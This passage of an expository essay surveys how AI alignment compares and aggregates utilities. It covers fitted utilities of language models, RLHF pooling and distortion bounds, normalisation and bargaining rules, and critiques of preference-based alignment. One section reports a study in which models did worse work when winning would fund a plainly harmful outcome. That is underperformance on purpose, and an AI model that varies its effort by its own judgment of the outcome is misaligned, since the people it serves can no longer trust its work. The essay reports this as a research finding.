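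The best evidence that the fitted utility scale is not arbitrary comes from a test with lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of the prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, and most increasing transformations of the scale would destroy this agreement. But, as with people, choices between gambles may not reveal strength of preference.

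### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this from the model's choices about saving different numbers of people from different countries. If the model were indifferent between saving 10 Americans and saving 1 Japanese person, that indifference would be an ordinal fact. The exchange rate of 10 to 1 would also be ordinal, as any marginal rate of substitution is.

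However, Mazeika and colleagues do not read the rates directly from such indifferences. They first fit a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives saved, and then find the numbers at which two countries' curves have the same utility. The curves usually fit well, and they exclude cases in which the fit is poor. Between numbers that they tested, the choice of curve probably makes little difference.

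But a single rate holds for every quantity only if a is the same for both countries. Suppose a is 1.25 and b is 0 for American lives, while a is 1 and b is 2.3 for Japanese lives. By the model's utilities, saving 1 Japanese person is then as good as saving about 6 Americans, but saving 100,000 Japanese people is only as good as saving about 63,000 Americans.

A high exchange rate need not indicate a strong preference, even when a is the same for both countries. If the constants b differ by 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 to 1 when a is 1, but 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. The model's preference between one life from each country is equally strong on the fitted scale in both cases, but its choices respond much less to the number of lives when a is 0.1. A rate of 10 to 1 may therefore result as much from low sensitivity to numbers as from bias between countries.

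### What the fitted utilities predict

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether GPT-4o has these preferences between countries. They asked it to compare the lives of people from the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its ratings ranked the countries. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. Khan and colleagues concluded that the apparent values depend largely on how researchers ask the question.

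Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for indifference in another way, by averaging each choice over both orders of the outcomes. They found that a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter whichever outcome comes first, so averaging gives a 50% choice rate and equal fitted utilities. The utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages or relabelled the options. But none of these variations included a neutral answer, and a 50% choice rate does not distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the outcomes.

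The two results are compatible if GPT-4o has slight preferences that appear only when it has to choose, or if it learned in training to answer questions about the value of lives neutrally. If it were exactly indifferent, it should not produce a consistent hierarchy when forced to choose. But the neutral answers are a good reason not to treat a rate of 10 to 1 as a trade the model would make in practice.

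The outcomes are also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not specify a common starting point. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for example, might assign little utility to news of a cure. Two models' utilities could then differ because of their beliefs rather than their values.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities predict behaviour beyond these choices. They fitted utilities to seven newer models, whose choices were as orderly as before, and the utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other AI models judged the work without knowing which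 outcome was on offer.

Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work written without one. They also tended to produce worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so they did not ignore the prize. The fitted utilities predicted which outcome a model would choose, but even large differences in utility did not predict how well it would work for that outcome.

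## Combining several people's objectives in one AI system

A chatbot has many labellers and users, and their preferences differ. A system that serves them all has to trade one person's gain against another's loss. A similar problem arises with a single user if the system is unsure what she wants, because it then has to weigh several possible objectives against one another.

### Why the scale decides the action

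Suppose Ana asks an AI travel agent to book a trip. The agent assigns equal probability to her caring mainly about comfort and mainly about cost.

| | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if she cares about comfort | 3 | 1 |
| Utility if she cares about cost | 1 | 2 |

The train has an expected utility of 2 and the coach 1.5, so the agent books the train. If we multiply the cost utilities by three, the train has 3 and the coach 3.5, so the agent books the coach. Any multiplier above two has this effect, yet multiplying a row by a positive constant changes none of the preferences that row represents, even between gambles.

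Tripling the cost utilities has the same effect as tripling the odds that Ana cares about cost, which would raise the probability from 50% to 75%. So giving the two objectives equal probability doesn't determine how much influence each has. The arithmetic is the same if Ana cares about comfort, Ben cares about cost, and they are travelling together. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but it doesn't specify the weights. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that if the agent simply adds up the numbers they report, either of them can manipulate the result by rescaling their own.

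### Equal range and equal variance

One solution is to normalise the objectives, which means rescaling them by a fixed rule so that they all share some statistical property. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several such rules, mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Its criterion is a principle of equal say, under which equally probable theories should have equal influence on the person's decisions.

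The zero-one rule gives every objective the same range. It is simple and gives the same result however finely we divide up the options. But it gives too much influence to objectives that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Her family's lives are a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, so under the rule she must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

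The rule can also make a choice between two outcomes depend on a third. In an example from Hall and colleagues, outcome A costs two people 2 and 4, B costs them 4 and 2, and C costs them 3 each. When each person's costs are scaled to the same range, A and B tie. If the costs of C change to 1 and 8, A wins, even though the two people's original costs for A and B are the same as before.

The paper tentatively favours equal variance, which divides each objective's utilities by their standard deviation. This uses the utilities of all the options, whereas equal range uses only the best and worst. Suppose an all-or-nothing objective gives five options a utility of 0 and five a utility of 1, while a graded one gives one option 0, one option 1 and the other eight ½. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22. Equal variance therefore gives the graded objective about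 2.2 times as much weight, relative to the other, as equal range does.

The weakness of equal variance is that the result depends on how we count the options. Suppose Ana and Ben ask an assistant to choose between the sea, the mountains and home. Ana gets a utility of 1 from the sea, Ben gets 1 from the mountains, and each gets 0 from everything else. Their standard deviations are equal, so the sea and the mountains tie. If the assistant instead lists a hotel by the sea and a tent by the sea separately, and Ana likes them equally, her standard deviation rises from 0.47 to 0.50 and Ben's falls to 0.43, so the mountains win. The paper avoids simple counting by weighting each option by its probability before any evidence comes in, but someone would have to choose those probabilities for an AI system.

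The designer must also decide whether to normalise over every option the system might face or only those in the current decision. If the current decision has only two options, normalising over those alone gives every objective the same gap between the two under any of these rules, so adding up the results amounts to a majority vote. With three objectives, such votes can produce a cycle, as the rankings of Ana, Ben and Carla did. Normalising over every option the system might face avoids this and allows more to be at stake in a decision under one objective than under another. But it requires information about where each option falls among everything the system might ever have to choose between. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies equal variance to an agent that makes a series of decisions, and finds a case in which the ranking of two options still depends on irrelevant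 alternatives.

One might object that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory on which little is at stake should perhaps have little influence. In response to this objection, the paper allows that equal say may have no bearing on how theories actually compare. Equal say could still be a reasonable policy for making decisions, but then the exchange rate comes from the policy and not from the objectives.

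### Bargaining

The designer could instead combine the objectives as if the people who hold them were negotiating. Suppose Ana's and Ben's departments share ten hours of computing time a day, and each department's utility is the number of hours it gets. If neither gets any time without an agreement, maximizing the product of their utilities, as Nash proposed, gives each five hours. Maximizing the sum would not determine how to divide the time, because every division of the ten hours has the same sum.

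However, bargaining can reward threats. Suppose that if they fail to agree, Ben will destroy work that took Ana's department 30 hours. Ana's benchmark is now −30, so if Ben gets x hours, the product of their gains is x(40 − x), which is largest when Ben gets all ten hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, is less extreme but still gives Ben eight.

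A designer can refuse to count threats when setting the benchmark, and no threats can arise between candidate objectives inside a single system in any case. But there is also no natural point at which negotiations between those objectives would break down, so the designer has to choose one.

### What training on pooled comparisons does

Developers who use RLHF often don't explicitly choose any of these rules. They pool everyone's choices and fit one reward function, as if a single person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user. When the reward function can assign any number to any answer, it ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins, which is a version of the Borda count.

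Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and developers add C, a slightly worse copy of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If developers test every pair equally often and people always follow their rankings, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, which is 70% overall. B therefore gets the highest reward in a Bradley–Terry fit, although most users rank A first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that a 2025 analysis found a way to reweight the fit so that it is robust to copies.

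Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, every user might lean slightly towards A, or 70% of users might always choose A and 30% always choose B. Both cases produce the same data if each user makes only one choice. But in the second case, B might still provide more utility on average, because the 30% might care much more than the 70%.

### How much utility comparisons can lose

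Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by dividing the highest average utility any model could give users by the average utility of the model that a training method produces. They define the method's distortion as the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations of users, even with unlimited data.

They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. If β is 10, they choose it 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time when they differ by 1.

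The paper's central example has a small minority with a strong preference. With β at 10, suppose about 9% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The remaining 91% get 0 from the special answer and 0.02 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it 55% of the time, so the special answer wins half its comparisons. Every other pair of answers also ties. Nothing in the data identifies the special answer, although its average utility is about 0.09 and that of the others is about 0.018. With one comparison per user and a long list of answers, any method will usually pick a different answer, with about a fifth of the average utility.

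The loss arises because choice rates level off. When the utility gap is small, the choice rate rises by β/4 per unit of utility, which is 2.5 if β is 10. But a gap of 1 can raise it by only 0.5 in total, from 50% to 100%. The ratio of these figures is five. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. As β approaches zero, people choose almost at random, but the factor approaches one, because choice rates then rise almost in proportion to utility differences.

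Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). NLHF treats training as a game between two models and aims for a model that no other model would beat more than half the time on average. The name refers to Nash's theory of equilibrium in games, not his product rule. The table gives the distortion of each method for large β.

| Method | Free to give any answer | Must stay close to the original model |
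|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | grows exponentially with β, or has no limit for a given β |
| NLHF | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Lowest possible with one comparison per user | about β/2 | about β/2 |

NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion because its model wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Choice rates limit how far apart average utilities can be, so that rival's average utility is at most about β/2 times the model's.

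RLHF does badly when the answers that people mostly compare differ from those the model can give. Suppose β is 10 and almost every comparison involves an excellent answer, c, that the original model hardly ever produces. The tuned model must stay close to the original, so it chooses mainly between two other answers, a and b. Of every 10,000 users, 9,998 get a utility of 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. The other two get 1 from b and 0 from a and c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because those two users nearly always choose it over c. If people rarely compare a and b directly, RLHF gives b the higher reward and chooses it, although a's average utility is about 500 times b's.

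These results require comparing utilities between people, which the choices alone don't let us do. Because β is the same for everyone, a person who chooses more consistently is treated as having stronger preferences. Distortion is also a ratio of utility levels, so it depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities in the example with the special answer would shrink that answer's advantage from a factor of five to 7%.

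The bounds describe the worst possible populations, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured average ratings in each group. In the group where NLHF did worst, the best single way of choosing coffees for everyone in the group would have given an average rating 1.28 times as high. Their own method reduced this figure to 1.08.

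Their method can give different answers to users in different groups, even when the groups overlap, and it achieves the best possible worst-case bound for every group at once. Suppose half of all users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, while the other half have the opposite utilities. Any single policy for all users has an average utility of ½, but a system that knows each user's group can achieve 1 without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. This works only if one person's answer doesn't affect other people. A system still has to trade off users' interests against public safety when it decides whether to explain how to make a poison.

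Asking each user for several comparisons would help less than one might expect. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer. Most voting rules that theorists recommend have this property, so they will rarely choose the special answer if it loses each of its comparisons, even by a tiny margin.

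### When everyone agrees

Comparing strengths of preference should be unnecessary when everyone prefers the same answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) tests reward functions against conditions like Arrow's, including his requirement that unanimous preferences be respected. Bradley–Terry rewards meet that requirement when every answer can be assigned any reward.

Real systems have to assign rewards to answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate rewards from features of the answers. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the proof that the usual ways of fitting the weights, including Bradley–Terry, can then rank an answer that everyone prefers below the alternative. The proof uses two answers with almost identical features, whose rewards must therefore be nearly equal.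 Ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit, and the weights that do so can fit other comparisons better. The same example shows that the fitted weights can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when other weights would.

The unanimous preference is ordinal, and the fitting formula overrides it because it treats a small reward gap as nearly a tie. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real preferences, but does not eliminate the violations. Making the algorithm efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

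### Choosing an objective by what one can defend

In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) propose a method for designing automated controllers for systems such as power grids, water and traffic. The designer first decides which comparisons between people she can justify, then chooses an objective that requires no others. They note that the first decision can be political as well as technical. For example, a city might have to decide whether its traffic system should give priority to vehicles that have already been delayed. A designer who starts with a preferred objective can also use the method to find out what information it requires.

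Hall and colleagues (2026) apply this procedure to the operator who must cut the output of household solar panels. Suppose again that one household could generate 4 kW and another 8 kW, but the grid can take only 6 kW. If the operator knows what a lost kilowatt costs each household, she can minimise the total cost. If a lost kilowatt costs the smaller producer twice as much as the larger one, the smaller producer generates its full 4 kW and the larger one generates 2 kW. If it costs the larger producer twice as much, the larger producer generates all 6 kW and the smaller one generates nothing.

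If she does not know these costs, Hall and colleagues recommend the product, with no generation as the benchmark. If she can tell only who is worse off, they recommend the worst-off rule. They also ask her to publish the comparison she relied on and her reason for it, for example, that all the households have identical panels and pay the same tariff.

Matt and colleagues (2026) prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and show that four existing schemes for cutting output are versions of it. They differ only in the least each household should get and the most it could claim.

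| Least it should get | Most it could claim | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All it could generate | 2 kW | 4 kW |
| Its own use | All it could generate | 2.5 kW | 3.5 kW |
| Its own use | Its own use plus an equal export allowance | 3 kW | 3 kW |
| All it could generate, less an equal cut | All it could generate | 1 kW | 5 kW |

The smaller household can receive anything from 1 to 3 kW depending on the reference points, so choosing them largely determines the allocation, as choosing an exchange rate would. Residents can debate reference points more easily than an exchange rate, since they can argue about whether people have a right to use their own power without measuring anyone's utility.

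The choice has practical consequences. Matt and colleagues simulated a small grid in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt. Maximising total output imposed very unequal cuts on households, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. Maximising the product of their exports also produced rather unequal cuts.

The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot. A household can fall back on using its own power, but it is less clear what each chatbot user should be able to claim, or what counts as receiving nothing.

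### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume that a system should satisfy people's preferences as far as it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), rejects this "preferentist" approach. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which may be impossible to reduce to a single scale. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, and expected utility theory does not exclude objectionable ones. If Ben enjoys seeing Ana humiliated, a sum of utilities counts his enjoyment in favour of humiliating her.

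They also argue that developers misinterpret their data. A labeller who marks an answer as less harmful is applying a standard, and may not prefer that answer all things considered. Averaging such judgements across labellers does not measure average welfare. This criticism applies even if we could put everyone's utilities on a common scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, and different systems could have different ones. This would avoid many utility comparisons. For example, people who disagree about how bad a breach of privacy is can still agree that an assistant should not disclose medical records.

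Later work on distortion and on control still aims to satisfy preferences, but it answers part of the objection. Brodkey and colleagues allow different answers for different users, while Hall and colleagues require designers to state and defend the standard they apply. Neither approach explains which preferences should count.

A defender of preferences can reply that standards still involve trade-offs. An assistant's standard for questions about drug doses has to settle how much risk to a few people is acceptable to help many others. The stakeholders could agree on a rule without agreeing on how to measure those harms and benefits. But if they negotiate the rule, it will depend partly on what happens if they fail to agree, as the result does with the product.
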